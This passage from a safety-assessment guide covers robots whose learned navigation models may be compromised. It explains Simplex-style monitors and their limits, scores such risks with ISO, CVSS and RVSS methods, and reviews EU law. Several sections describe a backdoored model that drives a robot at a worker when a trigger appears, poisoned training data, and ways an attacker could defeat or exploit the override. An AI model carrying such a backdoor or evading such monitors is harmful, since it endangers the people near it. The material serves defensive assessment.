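One solution is to request a controlled sit and start a separate timer that cuts motor power when it runs out, even if the robot hasn't sat down. Spot does something similar when it loses its control signal, sitting after 3 seconds and turning off its motors after 8. If compromised gait software kept the robot walking at 1.6 metres a second, it could cover 12.8 metres in those 8 seconds. A shorter time limit would reduce that distance but might make a working robot fall if it was still lowering itself. The assessor should ask whether the timer and the power switch work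 without the navigation computer.

Stairs remain a problem with either kind of stop. Boston Dynamics' older guide warns that Spot may slide or fall when it tries to sit on them, and standing still requires active balance. It is safer to keep people off a staircase while the robot uses it. Gates can do this if people can always open them to escape. Sensors at the top and bottom should confirm that the robot has left, because its own position estimate may be wrong.

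### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Another way to limit a compromised model is to check its commands before they reach the motors. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and one well-known version is the Simplex architecture. A monitor predicts what each command would do, and a backup controller takes over if the result would be unsafe. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by proof or thorough testing because both are much simpler than a neural network.

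Let s be the robot's current position and speed, and f(s, u) its predicted position and speed after command u. R is the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can still stop the robot safely. If the learned model proposes u_L and the backup proposes u_B, the command that reaches the motors is:

u = u_L if f(s, u_L) is in R; otherwise u = u_B

For a robot walking towards a person, the state is recoverable if:

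D > G(v) + m

Here D is the distance between them, G(v) is the gap that the robot needs to stop from speed v, and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2 metres and the earlier stopping gaps for a person walking towards Spot, the monitor needs to detect that person at these distances:

| Spot's speed | Detection distance needed | Within the depth cameras' 2-metre range? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.71 m | Yes |
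| 0.9 m/s | 2.37 m | No |
| 1.6 m/s | 3.72 m | No |

A monitor that relied on those cameras would therefore have to keep Spot close to its slow setting wherever people might approach. A separate sensor with a longer range could allow a higher speed, and the monitor would no longer share its cameras with navigation.

The design protects people only if three conditions hold. The monitor needs accurate information from a source that the attacker can't alter. Every motor command has to pass through the monitor, including commands from a tablet or test program. The backup has to work from every state in R. On a wheeled robot, the backup can simply apply the brakes, but on a legged robot this condition is hard to verify because the robot's balance depends on friction and where its feet land.

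The monitor also limits where and when the robot can move. Spot is 50 cm wide, so with a margin of 50 cm on each side it can't use a walkway narrower than 1.5 metres. A wide margin may keep the robot waiting whenever someone works beside its route.

False stops are another drawback. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and wrongly stops the robot once in a million checks would cause a false stop about every 28 hours of walking. If the robot spends a tenth of that time on stairs, a false stop would happen there about every 280 hours, and each one could cause a fall if the backup cuts motor power. Staff may respond to frequent stops by loosening the limits, so the assessor should compare the current settings with the approved ones.

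### When the override fails

An override protects people only from the movements that its monitor checks. A supplier's claim that an override makes a compromised model harmless is most believable for a wheeled robot on level ground with its own safety-rated scanner, low speed limits and brakes that don't need software, but the same limit applies there.

The override can't respond to a person its sensor doesn't detect. At a distance of 2.3 metres, the standard sensors on Clearpath's Husky vehicle typically detect only objects at least 0.2 metres high. They could miss the outstretched arm of someone lying beside a valve. Rain, snow and fog can also interfere with detection, and the vehicle's navigation software can't detect stairs or edges. Adding a verified controller wouldn't improve detection in any of these cases.

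A loose limit still lets an attacker cause dangerous movements. A monitor that stops Spot only above 1.6 metres a second would allow a collision at that speed, with a calculated force about seven times the limit for a leg. With the backdoored industrial arm, the researchers exploited the same weakness by choosing a wrong movement that stayed within the controller's limits. The TurtleBot3's ordinary control software also failed to prevent a collision in one triggered run, although nobody had verified that software as an override. An assessor should therefore work out the worst movement the limits allow and the injury it could cause.

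An attacker who controls both the model and the override can make them fail together. An attacker could gain this control if both run on the same computer, or if the same altered update replaces both. A separate safety controller can have this weakness too if staff change its settings from a laptop that also connects to the robot. The assessor should ask who can change the protective fields and speed limits, and whether a change requires someone to be physically present.

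The override itself can cause an injury. An attacker could send the robot up a staircase at normal speed, then place an object in the scanner's field to trigger a stop that cuts power. The override would work as designed, and the robot could fall on someone below. A monitor that checks only speed and distance also can't prevent the robot from blocking an escape route or skipping an inspection.

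## Scoring the risk

Once an assessor has traced how a compromise could lead to an injury and checked the protections, the site's managers will want to know how serious the risk is compared with the others they have to reduce. Machine-safety engineers estimate how bad an injury a machine could cause and how likely it is, while security specialists rate how easily an attacker could exploit a software flaw and how much damage would follow. Neither method was designed for compromised navigation models, so an assessor needs to know what each score leaves out.

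### Severity and probability in machine safety

ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery, defines risk as a combination of the severity of harm and the probability that it occurs. The probability depends on three things:

- how often and for how long people are near the hazard;
- how likely the hazardous event is, such as the robot turning towards someone;
- whether people can avoid or limit the harm, for example by stepping aside.

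ISO 12100 leaves the choice of scale to the assessor. ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, offers a risk graph for deciding how reliable a safety function has to be. The assessor makes three choices, and each combination leads to a required performance level.

| Injury | Exposure | If people can avoid the harm | If they can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | a | b |
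| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

In this graph, a serious injury is one that kills or normally leaves permanent damage. Bruises and simple cuts count as slight. Exposure can count as rare if people are near the hazard for at most a twentieth of the operating time and at most once every 15 minutes. A hazard requires performance level d if it could cause a serious injury, exposure is rare, and people have little chance of avoiding it.

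Spot's stop for external safety devices, which Boston Dynamics rates at level c, would fall one level short of that. Its stated failure rate is just above the limit for level d, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. But the level also depends on how the circuit is built and how well it detects its own faults, so a slightly lower failure rate might not be enough to reach it.

The graph assumes that the hazardous event will happen. The standard lets an assessor lower the requirement by one level if they can justify a low probability of the event. Fleet records might justify this for accidental falls but not for attacks, so the assessor should keep the higher level.

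### A construction site in Montréal

In 2021, *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, by Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, applied this kind of scoring to a building site in Montréal where the construction company Pomerleau planned to use a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The method starts with a worker survey, interviews and site visits. The assessor then rates each hazard for severity, exposure, occurrence and avoidance, and a flow chart turns the four ratings into a risk index from 1 (low) to 6 (high).

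The researchers published scores for 14 hazards, including these five:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Occurrence | Avoidance | Index | Measure | Index afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moving robot hits someone or something | Major | Frequent | High | Possible | 5 | Obstacle sensors and a safety distance | 1 |
| A vehicle or worker crushes the robot | Minor | Frequent | High | Impossible | 6 | Traffic lanes for the robot | 1 |
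| The robot can't stop | Minor | Rare | High | Possible | 3 | Emergency stop button | 1 |
| The robot's strength and speed | Minor | Rare | Low | Possible | 4 | Lower speed | 2 |
| Someone loads the wrong program | Minor | Rare | Low | Possible | 2 | Automatic brakes | 1 |

The last two hazards have identical ratings but different indices, with no explanation in the paper. A crushed robot also scores higher than a collision, because the same index covers damage to the robot and injury to people. An assessor should score injuries separately so that an expensive repair can't outrank them.

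None of the 14 hazards is a deliberate attack. The closest is running the wrong program, which the researchers treat as a rare mistake with minor consequences. An attacker would choose a program that could cause a major injury, and might wait until the victim could not escape.

A compromised model could also undo the collision score's drop from 5 to 1, which relies partly on obstacle sensors whose readings the model could ignore. Belzile and colleagues tell assessors to repeat the scoring after adding each measure, in case it creates a new hazard. Assessors can then also score each hazard as if an attacker had disabled every measure that shares a sensor or computer with the model.

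### How CVSS rates a software flaw

Security specialists usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which scores it from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams, maintains the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, classes scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical.

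The supplier or an outside analyst normally assigns the base score. Half of it concerns how hard the flaw is to exploit:

- where the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the internet to within touching distance;
- whether they have to get round a security measure;
- whether the attack needs particular conditions, such as good timing;
- whether they need an account on the system;
- whether someone else has to do something first, such as open a file.

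The other half concerns the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether the attacker can read data, change data or stop the system from working. The analyst rates this damage twice, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other system the attack affects.

CVSS version 4.0 added two ways to record a danger to people. The supplier can mark a flaw as a safety problem in a supplemental field, which never changes the score. FIRST warns that an empty field doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. The organisation using the product can also enter Safety as an environmental value, which does affect the score. It should do so if the flaw could predictably cause major injuries or death, but not if it could cause only minor injuries.

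CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, confirms in *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* that the top level of damage to other systems is available only if the user enters Safety. The base score in a public database therefore doesn't include this adjustment for injury, and the site has to add it.

CVSS scores come from expert judgement. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups and spread the resulting ranking over the scale. Experts therefore ranked a flaw that scores 8 above one that scores 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. According to NVD, CVSS measures severity, not risk.

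### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018), Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues proposed RVSS, a separate scoring system for robots, in response to CVSS 3.0, which had no value for human injury. Most of them worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company.

One of their examples was a device that plugged into a car and had a weak default password. An attacker could use it to make the car crash. CVSS 3.0 scored the flaw at 7.6, or 8.8 if the analyst recorded that it affected other systems. The researchers thought a difference of 1.2 points was far too small when people could die.

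The researchers also objected that CVSS gave a low weight to attacks that need physical contact, on the assumption that computers sit in restricted rooms, but many robots work where anyone can touch them. It didn't distinguish between a robot's external network and the internal one that connects its sensors and motors. It scored some flaws in shared software at zero because the software did nothing by itself, even though many robots might depend on it. The researchers also wanted older flaws to score higher, since robot makers often left them unfixed.

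RVSS adds ratings for safety and age to the CVSS 3.0 formula, along with more detailed ratings for the attacker's position. The researchers compared the two systems on four flaws.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Small educational robots accept commands without authentication | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Attackers on a nearby network can run commands on a telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Attackers can take over an industrial arm and disable its safety mechanisms | 10.0 | 10.0 |
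| Fault in communication software that many robots share | 0 | 5.9 |

The scores for the educational robots and the shared software support the case for RVSS, but the telepresence robot's score exposes a weakness. The researchers say this robot poses little danger because it moves slowly. It still gets the same score as an industrial arm with its safety mechanisms disabled, so an assessor couldn't use RVSS to decide which of the two to fix first.

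RVSS also gives an unknown effect on safety the same value as no effect, so an analyst who never checks gets a lower score. The paper gives the weight for a flaw reported between one and three years ago as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places, and only 1.2 reproduces the published score for the educational robots. The researchers chose and scored all four examples themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence that other assessors would get sensible results.

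CVSS 4.0 has since added a Safety value, which addresses part of their main objection, but their point about physical access still stands. Version 4.0 sorts flaws into three groups by ease of access and puts any flaw that requires physical contact in the least severe group unless the user changes the rating. That default suits a locked server room better than a walkway where contractors pass the robot every day.

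### One scenario under three systems

Suppose a technician is working on a narrow walkway with a railing on one side and pipes on the other. An attacker on the robot's Wi-Fi network has used a flaw to take over the robot's navigation computer without a password and replaced the navigation model with a backdoored one. When a printed sheet on the floor comes into the camera's view, the model drives the robot towards the technician at 1.6 metres a second.

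On the ISO 13849-1 risk graph, the assessor should rate the injury as serious, because the calculated force on the leg is about seven times the limit and the technician could also fall onto steel grating. If the robot passes people for ten minutes in an eight-hour shift, they are exposed about 2% of the time, which counts as rare if the passes are at least 15 minutes apart. The technician has no room to step aside. With these ratings, the graph requires a protective stop at performance level d.

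The attacker needs access to a nearby network but no account and no help from anyone else. Control of the computer lets them read data, change it and shut the system down, so the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. This gives a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7 (high). If the site selects the Safety value because the robot could seriously injure someone, the score rises to about 9.7 (critical).

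RVSS adds one number for ease of attack to another for impact. With the weights for this scenario and a newly reported flaw, the calculation is:

Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 1.0 ≈ 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × (0.915 + 1.2 × 0.35) ≈ 8.57

In this calculation, 0.62 represents access from a nearby network, 0.915 combines the three kinds of damage, and 0.35 represents danger to people. The total is about 11.4, which RVSS caps at 10.0. If the flaw could harm only the robot's surroundings, the score would still be 9.9.

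All three systems treat the scenario as serious, but they respond differently when the assessor changes a detail.

| Change to the scenario | ISO 13849-1 graph | CVSS 4.0 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level d | 8.7, or about 9.7 with Safety | 10.0 |
| The technician has room to step aside | Level c | No change | No change |
| A locked gate keeps everyone off the walkway | No stop needed there for collisions | 8.7, because Safety no longer applies | 8.8 |
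| The manufacturer fixes the flaw | Still level d | No flaw left to score | No flaw left to score |
| The backdoor came from poisoned training data | Still level d | No flaw in the robot's software to score | No flaw in the robot's software to score |

The machine-safety result depends on the walkway and the people on it. It stays the same when the manufacturer fixes the flaw, because the robot could still hit someone by accident. The security scores depend mainly on the software, so they stay high even when the robot is behind a locked gate, where an attacker could still steal data or disable it.

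Poisoned training data creates the biggest gap between the scoring systems. An analyst could score the weakness that let someone alter the data, but that weakness is in the supplier's systems, and the buyer may never hear of it. A robot can therefore have no known software flaws and still carry a backdoor. An assessor who looked only at CVSS scores would miss this route of compromise.

The assessor can use the performance level to decide how reliable the robot's stop must be, and the CVSS score to decide which flaw to fix first. A low CVSS score is no reason to accept a less reliable stop. Averaging the two would be meaningless, because a performance level is a requirement for the stop and a CVSS score ranks a flaw.

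### Estimating the chance of a collision

None of these scores gives the chance that the robot will hit someone. An assessor can estimate it if they first assume that the attack has already happened. In the walkway scenario, each time the robot encounters the trigger:

P(collision) = P(trigger works) × P(person in path) × P(protective stop fails)

Suppose that the trigger works with probability 0.835, someone is in the robot's path with probability 0.2 and the protective stop fails with probability 0.1:

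P(collision) = 0.835 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0167

That is about 1 in 60 per encounter. The chance of at least one collision in 30 encounters is:

1 − (1 − 0.0167)³⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the stop fails only once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of a collision over 30 encounters falls from about 40% to about 0.5%. A better stop can reduce the risk even if nobody finds the backdoor, as long as the attacker can't interfere with the stop.

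The 0.835 is the attack success rate that Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* for the TurtleBot3, a small laboratory robot. It isn't a collision rate, and the figure for a patrol robot driving at a person could be higher or lower. The other two probabilities are assumptions. A site can replace the 0.2 with its own count of how often people are in the robot's path, but it would need a great many tests to prove that a stop fails only once in 1,000 times.

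Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if they are independent, and an attacker can make them dependent. An attacker who knows where a crew works could use that place as the trigger, as Younesi and colleagues used the charging station, so that someone is nearly always in the robot's path when the trigger takes effect. An attacker who controls the robot's computer may also be able to disable the stop.

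| Assumption | Chance per encounter | Chance over 30 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first calculation | 1.67% | 40% |
| The stop fails once in 1,000 encounters | 0.0167% | 0.5% |
| The stop fails once in 10, and someone is always in the path | 8.35% | 93% |
| The attacker has disabled the stop | 16.7% | 99.6% |
| There is a 1 in 10 chance that the stop never works, and otherwise it always does | 1.67% on average | 10% |

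The last row has the same average chance per encounter as the first, but a much lower chance over 30 encounters, because in nine cases out of ten the stop works every time and more encounters add no risk in those cases. The 40% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. An assessor should ask whether a stop that failed once would probably fail again, as it would if someone had changed its settings.

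All these figures are for collisions, and some collisions cause no injury. The calculation over 30 encounters also assumes that staff do nothing after a near miss. If they took the robot out of service the first time it turned towards someone, there would be far fewer encounters.

### Whether to estimate the probability of an attack

To turn these figures into a yearly risk, an assessor would have to multiply them by the probability that someone attacks the robot in a given year. Risk specialists disagree about whether that probability is meaningful.

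One objection is the lack of data on attacks. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Multiplying it by more solid figures may give a result that looks far more precise than it is.

The other objection is that attackers, unlike worn bearings, respond to what the site does. If a site protects its Wi-Fi, an attacker may switch to the update system, so a low estimate for one route may be accurate only until the site closes an easier one. A low estimate could even make an attack more likely if it led the site to relax its protections.

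People who favour estimates reply that managers make the judgement whether or not they write it down. Managers who pay for a gate and postpone signed updates have in effect decided that one risk matters more than the other. A written estimate lets colleagues challenge that decision. It can also be a range, such as between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 a year, which shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

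This reply is convincing about comparing measures, but it doesn't supply the missing data. A range that wide can support almost any conclusion. An assessor can often avoid choosing a number by working backwards from the risk the site would accept. Suppose that it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a collision caused by an attack, and that an attack leads to 30 encounters. The highest acceptable probability of an attack is then:

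P(attack) = P(acceptable collision) / P(collision, given an attack)

With the stop that fails once in 10 encounters, the threshold for the chance of an attack is 0.0001/0.40, or 1 in 4,000 a year. With the stop that fails once in 1,000, it is 0.0001/0.005, or 1 in 50. If the attacker can disable the stop, it is about 1 in 10,000. Managers then only have to decide whether attacks are rarer than the threshold. Few could defend claiming that attacks happen less than once in 4,000 years, so the weaker stop would be hard to justify.

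### Methods that don't need an attack probability

Several established methods rate something else. An assessor can use them whether or not the site has to follow the standards they come from.

ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes methods for rating how feasible an attack is. In one, the assessor considers how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need. In the walkway scenario, an attack that takes an afternoon and exploits a published Wi-Fi flaw would rate as highly feasible. Poisoning a supplier's training data might take months and need specialist knowledge, so it would rate much lower. The assessor then combines feasibility with the severity of the impact.

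Critics of rating attacks by feasibility object that many easy attacks never happen because nobody has a reason to carry them out. Supporters can reply that motives are harder to observe than feasibility and can change overnight, for instance after a dismissal or a labour dispute. Feasibility can also change quickly. Once someone publishes a tool for poisoning a model, an attack that took an expert months may take a beginner a day, so an assessor should date each rating.

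IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks using simple means, and level 3 against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 protects against sophisticated attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. The site divides its systems into zones and sets a target level for each. For the walkway scenario, it might put the robot and its fleet server in one zone and the protective stop in another with a higher target level.

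Choosing a level still involves a guess about who might attack, so the probability remains open to dispute. But the method turns that guess into requirements the site can check, such as a login for every user. The assessor has to work out separately how badly a compromised robot could injure someone, because the levels don't cover that.

IEC TS 63074 is a technical specification that covers attacks that could prevent a safety-related control system from keeping a machine safe. An assessor following it would look for ways to block the protective stop or change its settings. A navigation model usually isn't part of the safety system, so the method could miss the backdoor. This doesn't matter for a collision on the walkway if the protective stop works regardless of what the model does, but a protective stop can't clear a robot from an escape route.

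STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the losses that the site wants to prevent. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed it for accidents, and others have extended it to security. The analyst draws a diagram of everything that gives or receives commands, then asks of each command whether someone could get hurt if:

- the controller doesn't give it when needed;
- the controller gives it when it shouldn't;
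- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

On the walkway, "walk forward" is an unsafe command when a person is within the robot's stopping distance. It is unsafe whether it comes from a backdoor, a false lidar reading or an ordinary bug, so the analyst can identify the hazard before knowing about any attack. The analyst can use the same questions to find that "cut motor power" is unsafe while the robot is on stairs above someone, a hazard that a list of software flaws would not reveal.

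Critics of STPA usually complain that it produces a long, unranked list of hazards, and that two teams may produce different lists. Supporters reply that a team can't rank a hazard it hasn't identified, and that someone can rank the list afterwards.

| Method | What it rates or identifies | Main gap for the walkway scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | How feasible each attack is, and its impact | Whether anyone has a motive |
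| IEC 62443 | The kind of attacker that each zone should withstand | How badly the robot could hurt someone |
| IEC TS 63074 | Attacks on safety-related controls | A compromised model outside those controls |
| STPA | Commands that are unsafe in a particular situation | Which hazard to deal with first |

These methods complement each other. An assessor could use STPA to find the unsafe commands, the ISO 13849-1 graph to set the required level of each safety function, and feasibility ratings to decide which routes of compromise to close first. If a route is hard to exploit but could cause a death, the assessor should record feasibility and severity separately, because a combined score could make it look the same as an easy attack that causes a bruise.

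## Establishing which safety standards and laws apply

An assessor has to separate legal duties from standards, which are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurance policy requires them. Legal duties bind the manufacturer or the employer even if nobody has written a suitable standard. No published standard covers every hazard of an inspection robot, so most of the binding duties come from law.

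In the EU, safety standards and laws connect through harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements that standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer can choose another method but has to justify it. In the United States, a voluntary standard mainly serves as evidence that an industry knew about a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it.

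### A path by market, robot and workplace

The assessor can work down this table for each robot. The workplace questions apply to every area the robot can physically reach.

| Question | Legal duties | Voluntary standards to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when did the supplier first provide this robot? | EU: the Machinery Directive before 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation from then on. US: mainly the employer's duties | – |
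| Does it stay upright without power? | The same either way | If yes, ANSI R15.08, parts of ISO 3691-4 and the draft ISO 26058-1. If no, the draft ISO 25785-1 |
| Does it carry an arm? | The same either way | ISO 10218, for the arm |
| Can members of the public come near it? | Duties to visitors as well as workers | ISO 13482 |
| Can it reach an area with explosive gas or dust? | Explosion-protection law for the equipment and the workplace | The IEC 60079 series |
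| Does a learned part protect people? | EU: possibly an outside assessment, and AI requirements by August 2028 | Standards on evidence for learned functions |

### Published standards and where they stop

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, on industrial robots, in February 2025. In this standard, a robot is essentially a programmable arm. Part 2 covers the installation of the arm in a workplace and now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. In a notice about a proposed new standard, the British trade association MTA points out that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. An assessor can use ISO 10218 for an arm mounted on Spot, but not for the walking body underneath.

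ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as vehicles that carry pallets or tow carts. These machines are for moving loads, so the standard is a poor fit for a robot that carries only its own cameras. The draft revision could mislead a buyer about this because it names "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of such a truck (ISO, 2026). The requirements for braking and detecting people are still a useful comparison for a wheeled robot, but less useful for a legged one. According to MTA, the standard excludes robots that have to balance.

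ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry. The draft revision from ISO (2024) includes professional and commercial uses as well as personal ones. It would apply to a robot that patrols a power station's visitor centre, but not to the same robot in the turbine hall.

ANSI R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install the robots. The standard applies whether or not a robot carries a load, so it fits a wheeled inspection robot best of the four. It doesn't solve the problem of stopping a legged robot safely, and it gives no presumption of conformity in the EU.

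### The drafts

ISO is preparing three standards that would fill some of these gaps. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with actively controlled stability, is the most relevant to Spot and ANYmal. ISO 26058-1 would cover other industrial mobile robots, and ISO 25874 would set requirements common to service and industrial robots.

| Draft | Robots it would cover | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
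| ISO 25785-1 | Legged robots and others that need active control to balance | Committee draft, with consultation under way |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots, apart from balancing robots and industrial trucks | Working draft, after a comment period |
| ISO 25874 | Service and industrial robots outside ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Second working draft, after a comment period |

A committee draft still has to pass a vote by national standards bodies, and usually a final vote after that, so a text at any of these stages in June was very unlikely to become a published standard by December 2026. ISO 26058-1 reached its stage on 18 December 2025, according to ISO data in the Serbian standards catalogue, and had been there for six months. An assessor should look up all three again before signing, and record the date.

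The German standards body DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. Adoption would help European manufacturers, but the standard would give a presumption of conformity only after the EU cited it in the Official Journal.

Both mobile-robot drafts apply to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. They leave out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A robot that patrols by itself but sometimes takes manual commands would still be covered. Each draft is a first part that deals only with the robot itself. ISO plans separate second parts about installing robots in a workplace, where many of the hazards on stairs and narrow walkways arise.

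### The gap in explosive and nuclear areas

ISO 25785-1, ISO 26058-1 and ISO 25874 all exclude from their scope hazards related to potentially explosive environments, nuclear environments and ionising radiation. Refineries, gas plants and nuclear sites are among the places where inspection robots are most useful.

The draft standards exclude explosion hazards, but they may still cover robots that work in explosive atmospheres. A manufacturer could follow ISO 25785-1 for collisions and falls and obtain an explosion-protection certificate for ignition. In the EU, Directive 2014/34/EU legally requires explosion protection for equipment that customers will use in explosive atmospheres. The certificate covers the risk that the robot ignites gas or dust, not the risk that it walks into a technician.

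Following both documents would still leave hazards that arise when an explosion-protected robot falls or stops:

- A fall can damage the explosion protection. The general standard, IEC 60079-0, tests most enclosures for surface industry with an impact of up to 7 joules. Spot's 3-metre fall on stairs would release about 960 joules. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the test concentrates the blow on one small spot, but passing it doesn't show that an enclosure would survive the stairs.
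- Explosion protection can make a legged robot fall. Some enclosures keep gas out with pressurised nitrogen, and the system may have to cut power if the pressure drops.
- A site can't simply add a safety-rated scanner or a wireless stop receiver. The added device needs its own explosion protection, and fitting it may invalidate the robot's certificate.

The assessor should ask the manufacturer for a single analysis that covers these combinations. Two separate certificates don't provide one.

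At nuclear sites, the site's own nuclear safety case usually has to cover the robot, including how radiation affects its cameras and memory. No single certificate is equivalent to the explosion-protection certificate used in a refinery.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. It applies to each robot that a manufacturer or importer first supplies for distribution or use in the EU on or after that date, even if identical robots were supplied earlier. Those earlier robots follow the Directive and can stay in use. The Directive has no explicit requirement on malicious tampering, so a customer taking delivery before the change should consider writing the Regulation's requirements into the contract.

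Two exclusions matter for inspection robots. The Regulation doesn't apply to mobile offshore units or machinery installed on them, so it may not cover a robot on a drilling rig that moves between fields. This exclusion doesn't extend to robots on fixed platforms. The Regulation also excludes machinery in a nuclear installation, but only if compliance might undermine nuclear safety, so an ordinary patrol robot at a nuclear power station would normally remain covered.

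Under the heading "Protection against corruption", the Regulation sets requirements that apply directly to several routes of compromise:

- Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption.
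- The robot must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The robot has to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not they are legitimate.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. Manufacturers and assessors may well disagree about what is foreseeable. A manufacturer could argue that backdoors in navigation models are not foreseeable because they have appeared only in laboratories. That argument is much weaker for a flaw that researchers have already reported in a similar robot, such as a Unitree robot's acceptance of altered firmware.

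These requirements address attacks on a delivered robot better than they address poisoned training data. If a backdoor was already in the model that the manufacturer approved, the robot would correctly report the approved version and record no change. The manufacturer still has to prevent errors in the control logic from creating a hazardous situation. But the Regulation in its original form doesn't explicitly require anyone to check where training data came from, so the assessor needs to get that information from the supplier.

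#### Robots that travel by themselves

The Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must stay in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. On an open refinery walkway, detection devices are usually the only practical option.

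The machine also needs a supervisory function that lets someone monitor it remotely, stop it or move it to a safe position. The assessor should check whether this function relies on the robot's own cameras, because an attacker could falsify their images.

#### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For a short list of machines, the Regulation requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to do this work. The list includes machinery with embedded systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The notified body assesses only those systems.

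*Autonomous inspection robots*, from the Innovation Sandbox for AI, applies this rule to ANYmal. The sandbox is a Canton of Zurich programme that worked with ANYbotics and legal researchers. The paper's general view is that inspection robots will meet the definition because they use machine learning to avoid collisions. According to the paper, obstacle avoidance, locomotion and inspection software might need certification, while the manufacturer could assess the legs and housing itself.

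The sandbox team also sets out the opposite argument, that a learned obstacle-avoidance system can't be "ensuring" a safety function because nobody can yet verify its safety. The team doubts that such arguments would succeed in court. This doubt seems justified because the Regulation defines a safety function by its protective purpose, so an unverified system can still count as ensuring one.

It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before delivery counts as "self-evolving". The Regulation's wording gives some support to a narrow reading that excludes such networks, because it refers to a machine's learning phase and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale. Spot's gait network changes only when Boston Dynamics sends an update. On a broader reading, learning from data is enough, and the sandbox team doesn't ask whether ANYmal keeps learning on site. The narrow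 reading is closer to the text, but a manufacturer who relies on it may have to withdraw robots if an authority disagrees.

An assessor can use the legal argument without settling it. If the manufacturer says that no learned part performs a safety function, the site can't count learned obstacle avoidance as protection for people. The manufacturer then has to show what else detects people, or keep the robot in an enclosed zone.

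If the rule does apply, the manufacturer can ask the notified body to examine one representative robot, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each robot separately. The sandbox team recommends the first option for ANYmal but warns that frequent updates make it slow. ANYbotics updates its system every quarter, so the assessor should check which software version the certificate covers.

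### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A robot's model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an outside assessment, or if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first route for machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk AI in machines no longer has to meet most of the AI Act directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that lawmakers wanted to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the practical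 effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation, at the latest |

The added requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. Data governance matters most for poisoning, and the sandbox team found no similar duty in the Machinery Regulation when it compared the two laws. A manufacturer could therefore supply a robot in 2027 that meets the Regulation without documenting where the training data came from.

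The Omnibus also clarified that a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger them also qualifies, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. A gait network meets the second test because a fault could make the robot fall on someone.

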